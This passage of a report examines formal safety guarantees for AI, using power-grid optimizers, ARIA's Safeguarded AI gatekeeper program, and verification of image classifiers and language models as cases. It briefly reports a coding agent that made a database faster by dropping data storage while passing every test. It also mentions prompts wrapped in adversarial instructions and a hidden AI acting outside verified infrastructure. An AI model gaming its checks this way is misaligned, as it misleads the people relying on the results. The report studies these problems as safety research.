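In the grid proofs, the world model consists of the operating domain, which specifies the loads that can occur, and the power-flow equations, which determine the voltages and flows that result from a dispatch. For a single moment, this closely matches the world model in the definition. But the definition's world model also describes the next state of the world, which the grid proofs leave out. The blackout in Spain and Portugal showed that changes over time can matter to safety, so the grid's world model doesn't meet the requirement to cover every relevant effect.

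The specification is the list of limits on generators, voltages and lines. Engineers and regulators chose these limits through a process that falls short of collective deliberation, but the limits do reflect a public judgment about acceptable risk. The N-1 criterion, for example, is a decision to tolerate the risk of two simultaneous failures but not of one.

Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish between specifications for a system's outputs and specifications for outcomes in the world, which require a world model. The AC-OPF certificates of Giraud and colleagues don't fit neatly into either category. For the networks that predict generator settings, the certificates cover only outputs, because they do not cover the power-flow solver that acts as the world model. For the networks that predict voltages, the certificates also cover line currents, but only in the predicted state, which may differ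 from the real grid's state.

The verifier is the closest match. Dalrymple and colleagues let it return a range of values and keep narrowing that range as it runs. Branch and bound does this with the range between the worst violation found and the limit proved. But Dalrymple and colleagues also want the verifier to supply a proof certificate that outsiders can audit, and most of the tools used on the grid return only a verdict or a bound.

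### Megawatts instead of probabilities

The grid proofs match the definition least closely in their output. The definition requires a value between 0 and 1, often a probability, whereas the grid proofs give the size of a violation in megawatts or per unit and don't assign probabilities to loads.

Suppose we define $\psi$ as the lowest probability of respecting every limit across all the load distributions that the world model allows. The operating domain specifies only which loads are possible, so the allowed distributions include one that always produces the worst load in the domain. If that load breaks a limit, $\psi$ is 0, and otherwise it is 1. Venzke and colleagues' proof that no load can overload a line on the 57-bus grid gives a $\psi$ of 1. $\psi$ is 0 both for a network that exceeds a limit by 1 MW at a single load and for one that exceeds it by 500 MW at half of the loads.

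A different specification would keep information about the overload's size. An engineer who considers a 10 MW overload intolerable could let $\psi$ fall linearly from 1 at no overload to 0 at 10 MW. The one-neuron network, whose worst overload is 1 MW, would score 0.9. If a cruder verifier proved only that the overload never exceeds 3 MW, it would return the range from 0.7 to 1. This satisfies the formal definition, but the score is no longer a probability.

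A regulator might need to know how likely harmful events are. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to be able to limit how many harmful events of a given size happen each year. The grid proofs give the size but not the frequency. Calculating the frequency would require adding a distribution of loads to the world model, and the result would depend on how well that distribution describes cold snaps and other rare conditions.

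### Where the grid work falls on the paper's scales

Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible world models from 0 to 5, specifications from 0 to 7 and verifiers from 0 to 10, according to how much safety each would provide if it worked. They don't place grid optimizers on these scales, but their descriptions are specific enough for a reader to do so.

The grid's world model is at about Level 3, which covers models that human experts have fully audited, although that level is described for probabilistic models and the power-flow equations are deterministic. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a *sound abstraction* of fundamental physics, meaning roughly that it includes everything the real system can do. DC-OPF can't reach Level 4 because it excludes the losses that every real line has. The convex relaxations of AC-OPF come closer, since they contain every state that the AC equations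 allow. But the proof covers only those equations, which also simplify the grid.

At Level 5, there is no world model, and the specification holds in every possible world. Clipping a generator's setting to its permitted range gives this kind of guarantee, because the setting is within the range whatever happens elsewhere on the grid. This guarantee is also among the least informative in the grid work, so a high level on one scale doesn't mean the whole guarantee is strong.

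The grid specifications are at Level 3, which covers hand-written rules about limited properties that are fairly easy to express. Level 6 covers comprehensive safety properties that take substantial effort to formalize. A grid specification that included equipment failures, protection settings and how voltage changes over time would be much closer to Level 6.

The grid work does best on the scale for verifiers, where its methods cover most of the range:

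| Evidence about a grid proxy | Level | Description of the level |
|---|---|---|
| Average violation on a standard benchmark | 2 | A standardized set of tests |
| Largest violation among random loads | 3 | Randomized tests from a template |
| Gradient search for bad loads | 5 | A search that uses the system's internal states |
| Certified bound from a sound verifier | 9 | A bound that the true risk can't exceed |
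| Proof that the proportional repair balances supply and demand | 10 | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

Dalrymple and colleagues consider Level 8 or above necessary for strong guarantees. Certified bounds qualify by the kind of claim they make, although Level 9 concerns the probability of failure and the grid bounds concern its size. A Level 9 bound can still be useless, as with the 3,820 pu bound on generator power, because the scale ranks how trustworthy the number is, not whether it is acceptable. The encoding in which Venzke and colleagues fixed neurons based on samples belongs below Level 9 unless someone proves that those neurons never switch.

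### ARIA's gatekeeper

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice. Balancing the power grid was one of its main examples from the start. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the plan to use advanced AI to build a "gatekeeper" that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits for a particular application. It puts the cost of balancing Britain's grid in 2022/23 at £7 billion, so even a small improvement could save a lot of money.

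David Dalrymple, lead author of the 2024 paper, directed the program. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) explains how the process would work for a grid. Engineers, with help from AI, would first write equations for the grid's physics and its safety requirements, such as a minimum voltage or a minimum number of minutes of backup power. An AI system would then produce a controller specific to that grid and a proof that the controller stays within the limits. A separate program would have to check the proof before anyone used the controller. After that, operators would continuously monitor whether the real grid still matched the model.

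Dalrymple opened the article with the blackout in Spain and Portugal, which investigators later found had begun with voltage inside its official limits.

ARIA originally divided the program into three strands: mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. For the machine-learning strand, ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single nonprofit to develop the AI capabilities that the gatekeeper process needed. According to ARIA, up to five teams received funding for three and a half months to write full proposals. ARIA cancelled the strand in late 2025, shortly before applications closed.

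ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, gives the main reason. Each of the last four or five leading AI models had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general-purpose models would soon acquire most of the necessary skills anyway, which made a dedicated team much less valuable. He also thought he would probably select none of the applicants.

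Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, gives another reason in the program's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, from May 2026. The original aim was partly political, because a successful demonstration might persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely, so the program now concentrates on making society more resilient. The £18 million went to the mathematical tools.

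ARIA also redirected the applications strand toward cybersecurity and dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems such as grids. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page explains that the program had assumed developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and that this assumption turned out to be wrong. None of these reasons is a technical failure of the gatekeeper. But without the second round, the program lost its planned way to test the idea on physical infrastructure.

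### ARIA's present toolkit

The program now aims to build open-source tools that large numbers of AI agents can use to produce formally verified software, hardware designs and control systems. ARIA lists 22 theory projects that are to define languages for world models, specifications, neural controllers and proof certificates. Other teams are to build a database that checks proofs as part of storing results, so that every theorem in it is true if the checker and its axioms are correct.

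Another strand develops ways for people to examine what the agents produce. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, most of the remaining risk will be in the specifications and assumptions, which people will need to audit carefully. The grid work supports this, because a small program can check whether a proof follows from the power-flow equations but not whether a line's recorded reactance is correct.

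The revised plan also covers change over time, which the grid proofs do not. Ammann thinks it may be intractable to find a conventional proof that a neural network controlling a power grid keeps the grid stable, so she proposes *neural certificates* instead. The idea comes from Lyapunov functions, which assign a number to every state of a system and prove stability if that number keeps falling.

For example, suppose a controller reduces any deviation $x$ from the grid's normal frequency to $0.8x$ within a second. Let $V(x) = x^2$. After one second, $V$ has fallen to $0.64x^2$ from any starting deviation, so the deviation must shrink toward zero. We only had to check one step from every state, instead of following the grid through every possible future. On a real grid, nobody could write $V$ by hand, so a second neural network would learn it. A verifier would then check that $V$ falls after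 one step from every state in the domain. This is a worst-case problem like those in OPF.

ARIA still names grid balancing as a possible demonstration, alongside secure software and hardware, supply chains and clinical trials. The plan's longer list of potential uses includes energy dispatch and transmission planning. But the current demonstrations are in cybersecurity, where ARIA is funding eight projects. The program ends in 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether there will be another call for applications that year.

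The grid may also benefit from the cybersecurity work. In the ARIA interview, Dalrymple preferred a formally verified firewall as the first demonstration, because power grids and other infrastructure now use the internet for connections that once had their own wires. A proof for a firewall would show that certain attacks can't get through, but it wouldn't establish whether a dispatch overloads a line.

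### SAGEflex

ARIA's first round of applications included a grid project at the University of Oxford, which ran from February 2025 to May 2026. Oxford's *SAGEflex* page describes the problem as coordinating millions of batteries, heat pumps and electric cars. Central dispatch can't handle so many devices, because the calculation is too large and every device would have to communicate with the control center. An alternative is to train a separate AI agent for each device, but grid operators have not adopted it because it lacks safety guarantees. The project planned to build test problems and a software platform, then extend the platform to work with ARIA's gatekeeper.

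The main published result is a training method. In *GradMAP*, Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn (2026) trained 1,000 agents on a standard model of a local distribution grid with 123 buses. Each agent is a neural network that controls one device in one home. It sees only local information and doesn't communicate with the other agents.

During training, a full AC model calculates the voltages that result from all the agents' decisions. The software then works out how each violation would change if each home used slightly more or less power, and adjusts the networks to reduce both cost and violations. This calculation is slow, so the method reuses each result for several adjustments, as long as the agents' decisions stay close to those that produced it. Training took 15 minutes on one workstation graphics processor, three to five times faster than comparable methods. On new test cases, the agents' costs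 and violations were among the lowest of the methods compared.

These agents fit the 2024 definition better than OPF proxies do in one respect. They act repeatedly over time, and the model tracks how each decision changes a battery's charge or a home's temperature. But they have no verifier. The evidence that voltages stay within limits is good performance on test data, the weakest of the four kinds of guarantee for grid proxies. The model enforces each device's physical limits, for example by preventing a full battery from charging, but keeping voltages within limits depends on what the agents have learned.

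The design also makes it harder to add a safeguard later. A runtime check on a central proxy can examine the whole dispatch before anyone uses it. Here, no agent has access to the other 999 agents' next actions, so none can calculate the resulting voltages. A guarantee would need a proof about all the agents together, or limits on each home strict enough to be safe whatever the other homes do.

PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* page lists one other key output, a demonstration that AI data centers could help stabilize the grid's frequency by adjusting their processors' power limits. It lists no result for the third objective, the gatekeeper.

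### One line of defense among several

*The Singapore Consensus* (2025) gives an idea of how this research stands in the wider field. It came out of a conference that April with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Tegmark, Russell and Bengio, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, were on the eight-person committee that drafted the document, so it isn't an independent verdict on their proposal. But the committee revised the draft in response to comments from the other participants, who included researchers from leading AI companies and government institutes.

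The document groups research topics, without ranking them by importance, into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment, on the principle that several imperfect layers of protection are better than one. "Guaranteed safety by design" is one of six topics under developing systems; others include curating training data and making models more truthful. It covers rewriting what networks learn as verified code, world models with formal guarantees, and assembling large systems from small verified components. The document also lists formal verification among the methods for checking a finished system, along with stress tests and attempts to understand a model's internal workings.

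*The Singapore Consensus* states that these methods could not yet provide strong assurances about how the most advanced AI systems behave. It names three uses of formal verification: proofs about the code that AI systems write, about the software around those systems and about the measures that contain them. ARIA's toolkit has since also moved toward verifying what AI produces.

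## Would the method work where no such equations exist?

Five conditions make grid optimizers unusually easy to verify. The limits are written as equations, each load stays within a known range, and the networks are small. A computer can also check any single dispatch with little computation, and a conventional solver can compute a replacement for one that fails.

A proof in advance needs a written specification, a bounded input domain and a small network. Checking each output needs a specification, a check that takes little computation and a safe fallback. Output checks can therefore still be used with an enormous network, but both approaches fail without a specification.

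| Condition | Grid optimizer | Learned controller | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written specification | Limits on power, voltage and current | Inequalities for stability and safety | Only for substitutes, such as robustness to small pixel changes | Only for narrow properties, such as what a program must do |
| Bounded inputs | Yes, up to about 1,500 loads | Yes, often two to six variables | Only around chosen images | Only around chosen prompts |
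| Small network | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Cheap check of one answer | Yes | Yes, if a model predicts the next state | No | For some code and mathematics |
| Safe fallback | Conventional solver | Simpler controller, if it takes over in time | Depends on the use | Refusing, for some tasks |

### Controllers with stability proofs

A feedback controller repeatedly measures the state of a system and chooses the next action, as a thermostat does. Engineers can write its requirements as inequalities. In the earlier example of a Lyapunov function, a controller reduced any deviation $x$ from the grid's normal frequency to $0.8x$ within a second, which proved stability. The same one-step reasoning can prove safety. Suppose generators disconnect if the frequency is off by more than 0.5 Hz. Each step reduces a deviation of up to 0.5 Hz to at most 0.4 Hz, so a frequency that starts in the safe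 range can never leave it.

A verifier has to allow some tolerance in this kind of proof, because the Lyapunov function $V$ is zero at the target and can't fall further. In one example from Li and colleagues, $V$ has to shrink by at least 10% per step, within a tolerance of 0.000001. Meeting this condition proves that $V$ will fall to about 0.00001, but not that it will reach zero.

The 2026 verification competition included 12 problems about learned safety certificates. According to Ladner and colleagues, each proof must cover the whole bounded state space, just as a grid proof covers every load in the domain. But these systems have only two to six state variables, so a verifier can divide the space into small boxes. The networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

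The weak point is the model of how the system moves. Another set of problems in the competition concerns a four-rotor drone, simplified to two dimensions. The designers of these problems replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them, so that the verifier only had to handle ReLUs. A proof of stability therefore applies only to the network's approximation of the simplified drone.

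Engineers can allow for the model's error if they know how large it might be. Suppose the real frequency deviation after one second can differ from the predicted $0.8x$ by up to 0.01 Hz. The deviation is then certain to shrink only while it is larger than 0.05 Hz, because $0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.05$. This guarantee is weaker but still useful. Without a limit on the model's error, the proof guarantees nothing about the real system.

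Controllers therefore meet most of the conditions, at least when they have few state variables. A fallback is harder to provide than on the grid, since a drone can't hover safely while a solver runs. A simpler controller has to take over while the drone can still recover.

### Image classifiers

No formula defines the correct label for an image, so researchers usually test whether an image classifier is robust to small pixel changes instead. They take an image that a person has labeled and ask whether any change within a set limit could alter the network's answer. The limit is a fraction of the full brightness range. A limit of 8/255, for example, lets every color value in every pixel move by up to about 3% of that range.

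Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks that their developer trained to be easy to certify. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and TinyImageNet has 200 categories. For each network, the verifier α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per image on 10,000 test images. All figures are percentages of those images.

| Images and allowed change | Network | Correct on ordinary images | Correct and certified | Timed out |
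|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 |

The standard network trained for changes of 8/255 labeled 57% of ordinary images correctly but had a certificate for only about 35%. Timeouts explain little of that gap. If all the other uncertified images have counterexamples, then a barely visible change could make the network mislabel about 20% of the test images that it had labeled correctly, measured as a share of the whole test set. For the wide network at 2/255, timeouts account for more than half of the gap, so its robustness on those images is unknown. Training for robustness also reduces accuracy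 on ordinary images. The standard CIFAR-10 network labeled 84% of them correctly when trained for the smaller change and 57% when trained for the larger one. By contrast, Giraud and colleagues' training for better worst-case bounds had little effect on the cost of the predicted dispatch.

Even a perfect certified score would be a much weaker result than correct recognition. A network that answers "cat" for every image is perfectly robust, because no pixel change alters its answer. Certified accuracy doesn't reward such a network, because it also requires the right label, but people supply those labels only for the test images. For a new, unlabeled photograph, a verifier could show that small changes wouldn't alter the network's answer, but not that the answer is right.

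The allowed changes also leave out most of what happens to real photographs. Shifting a picture one pixel to the left makes no difference to a person, but where black fur meets a white wall, it can change a pixel's brightness by almost the full range, far more than the allowed 8/255. The proof doesn't cover fog or a new camera angle either.

One way to cover more realistic variation is to have a second network generate the images. In a problem set from Stony Brook University, a generator draws the view from a car with another vehicle ahead, using only five inputs: the distance to that vehicle and four numbers that vary the surroundings. The property to prove is that the network being verified estimates the distance correctly from the generated picture. This is much closer to what a driver needs, and five inputs are few enough to search. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator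 can draw, so the generator takes the place of the grid's equations, even though it isn't based on any law of physics.

### Language models

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ texts of 100 tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, point out that if a verifier can only run the model and look at its output, it may have to try every text in the domain. Proofs about all inputs therefore need a domain with some structure, such as every text that follows a certain grammar.

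Bound propagation avoids trying each text separately, but it doesn't yet scale to a whole language model. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked mainly with GPT-2, which is small and old by current standards. They took a sentence, collected synonyms for each word, and built a continuous region containing the numerical representations of all of them. Passing that region through the entire model makes the bounds too loose, so they verified individual layers. These proofs can be joined into one for the full model only if each layer's output region fits inside the input region assumed for the next. At one of GPT-2's layers, the region they could handle was about five times too small for this.

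Researchers often study a language model through a simpler stand-in whose parts have readable labels. Ladner and Althoff bounded how far the stand-in can differ from the original, but they did not verify whether the model is safe. Training with the verifier in mind cut the bound by about 90%. However, the model itself predicted a different next token after 21% of the single-synonym changes, so a claim that it is robust to synonyms would be false for many sentences. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also covers GPT-2, again by certifying attention layers one at a time.

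Guarantees for larger models are possible if they concern one prompt at a time. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a model's response to a given prompt is acceptable. The method builds a tree of possible responses, always extending the most probable unfinished one. Suppose the complete responses found so far have a total probability of 0.90 for acceptable ones and 0.03 for unacceptable ones. The other 0.07 belongs to responses still unresolved, so the true probability of an acceptable response is between 0.90 and 0.97. If the operator requires 0.99, the method has already proved that the prompt is risky. Like branch and bound, it can stop at any time and still return valid bounds.

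This worked on models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, far more than any grid proxy has. Wadhwa and colleagues also sampled prompts that surrounded a request with adversarial instructions. For every model and task they tested, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of such contexts were risky.

Someone still has to define "acceptable" by supplying a program that reads a response and returns yes or no. The program could be a search for private data, a tool that scans code for security flaws, or another neural network that rates toxicity. Wadhwa and colleagues state that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so their bounds are only as good as the chosen program. On the grid, this program multiplies a dispatch by a matrix and compares the result with the limits, but no such calculation exists for medical advice or a political argument.

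### Objections to formal guarantees for general AI

Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* responds to Tegmark and Omohundro and to Dalrymple and colleagues. Dickson expects formal verification to keep improving software but not to give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

One reason is that nobody has an adequate world model. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless would mean predicting its effects on the human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, compares asking for such a proof to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

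A reader replying to Dickson's essay objects that the proposals don't require anything so ambitious. A DNA synthesizer could come with a proof that it can't make any pathogen on a list of known ones. That is a property of the machine, so nobody has to simulate a patient to check it. The reader is right that this is much easier, but the guarantee is also much narrower, because it doesn't cover dangerous sequences outside that list.

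In the essay's discussion on the forum LessWrong, Omohundro replied to Dickson that known physics already describes everything in ordinary experience and that each branch of engineering has formal models based on it. Another participant replied that knowing the fundamental laws doesn't tell us how to derive a usable model from them. Engineers fill the gap with measurements and large safety margins. The Spanish blackout supports this second view. The physics of voltage was well understood, but the cascade also depended on how individual plants had set their protection equipment, which no law of physics determines.

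The lack of a formula for harm is a separate problem, and better physics wouldn't solve it. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone posts it out of context, so even a complete record of which statements are true wouldn't define misinformation. Software has the same difficulty. A participant in the LessWrong discussion contrasted the requirement that a program never run two motors in opposite directions at the same time with the requirement that it never trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. Engineers can state and prove the first, but to state the second precisely, they would need a description of every system the program might contact.

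Dickson also warns against mistaking a proof about a model for a proof about the world. Engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, but the proof covered only errors in the code. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so removing every bug would still leave about 80% of that risk. A proof also has to describe the machine in use. A buyer can't easily tell whether a device has a hidden defect, and someone using a chatbot online can't tell whether the model answering is the one the proof covers. Dickson concludes that any such guarantee would require intensive and continuous physical inspection.

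This last objection is strong against a claim of absolute safety, but it applies to every engineering calculation. A proof can still rule out many failures, as in the frequency example, if it states a margin for model error and someone can justify that margin.

### Verifying what an AI produces

Omohundro's most practical reply is to check a proof attached to each output rather than the AI's internals, as with the proof-carrying code described earlier. The size of the neural network and the range of its possible inputs then no longer matter.

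Omohundro also stresses that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. The immediate aim is to protect infrastructure, for instance with hardware that provably can't leak its cryptographic keys. The plan to replace neural networks with verified code depends on how much of their knowledge fits into code, and Tegmark conjectures that more of it will fit as systems get smarter. If he is wrong, some of the most valuable abilities will remain in neural networks that nobody can verify.

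Checking outputs suits a dispatch or a compression program, where people can say exactly what a correct result is, but it helps much less with an AI system that negotiates, gives advice or manages staff. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion raised the problem of an AI that acts outside the verified infrastructure. Omohundro agreed that a hidden AI could be a huge problem and called the intermediate period, before all AIs run on a single proven infrastructure, the most dangerous. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to build verified tools but argues that this can't replace other safety work, partly because tools alone would not compete with generally capable AI.

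### Proofs have become cheap

Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would probably help with proving theorems, but saw little evidence that it would help as much with models and specifications. The prediction about theorems has quickly come true. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 articles with new mathematical results, each of which took its models three hours on average. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model formally verify a paper.

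Formal proofs have also become more feasible for software. They used to require years of expert work, which was too much for most projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

AI can also write the verifiers. Vibecheck, the tool written with Claude Code, came second of 13 in the main track of the 2026 competition. Ladner and colleagues give it 2,278.6 points, compared with 2,344.0 for the winner, α,β-CROWN, and 1,813.6 for third place. It settled 3,108 of the 3,373 problems, 56 fewer than the winner. Vibecheck mostly combines techniques other researchers had already published, though its developers think its branch-and-bound solver may be new.

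Vibecheck has no incorrect results on record, which is good evidence that it works but not proof, since AI-written code can contain bugs like any other code. AI could also help by writing verifiers that output proof certificates.

If guarantees were easier to prove, grid proxies could have better tools for the AC equations and perhaps a new certificate whenever the grid's layout changes. Easier proofs would reveal problems in a bad neural network sooner, but they wouldn't make it safe.

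### Specifications are still difficult

*Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that recently made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data. The result passed every test, and a proof might also have missed the problem unless someone had specified that the database must keep the data it is given.

Lorica also describes a compression program with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always restores the original. That requirement is short, exact and clearly worth having, but a program that leaves every file unchanged and saves no space would also meet it.

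In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI models from 2025 could write specifications for 164 simple programs. One program sorts every third item of a list and leaves the rest alone. A correct specification must require that the new list contain the same items as the old one. Without that condition, a program could write zero in every third position and still satisfy the other requirements. The researchers therefore checked whether each specification accepts correct results and rejects wrong ones.

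The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed the test for 28% of the programs. The test required the model to prove that each correct result satisfied the specification, and when it tried to do this for specifications that experts had written, only 30% passed. So the low score is probably due more to the model's limited ability to find proofs in late 2025 than to problems with its specifications. Better provers will remove that obstacle, but someone still has to supply the correct and incorrect results, which is easy for sorting a list but very hard for harm to society.

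Translating a requirement into formal language can also change its meaning. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow and found that the argument Lean checked doesn't correspond to the written one, so the check doesn't show that the written proof is right. They also proved that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. This doesn't prevent experts from carefully translating one short specification, but it is a reason for people to read the formal version as well as the English one.

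Making proofs easier to produce does help indirectly with specifications, because a failed proof often reveals a missing assumption. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how the head of Claude Code used an AI model to formalize some of Anthropic's software, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. They argue that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications and models. Their company has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells verification services, but the grid example supports their argument.

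Suppose an operator asks an AI system for a dispatch program for the toy grid, with a proof that the line from A to C never carries more than 50 MW. A program that switches off both plants meets this requirement, and the proof is very short. Adding the power-balance equation rules that program out. Adding the cost rules out programs that always run the expensive plant more than necessary. The operator also has to remember to ask for a dispatch that survives the loss of a line. An AI system might suggest each of these additions, but checking the proof won't reveal a missing requirement.
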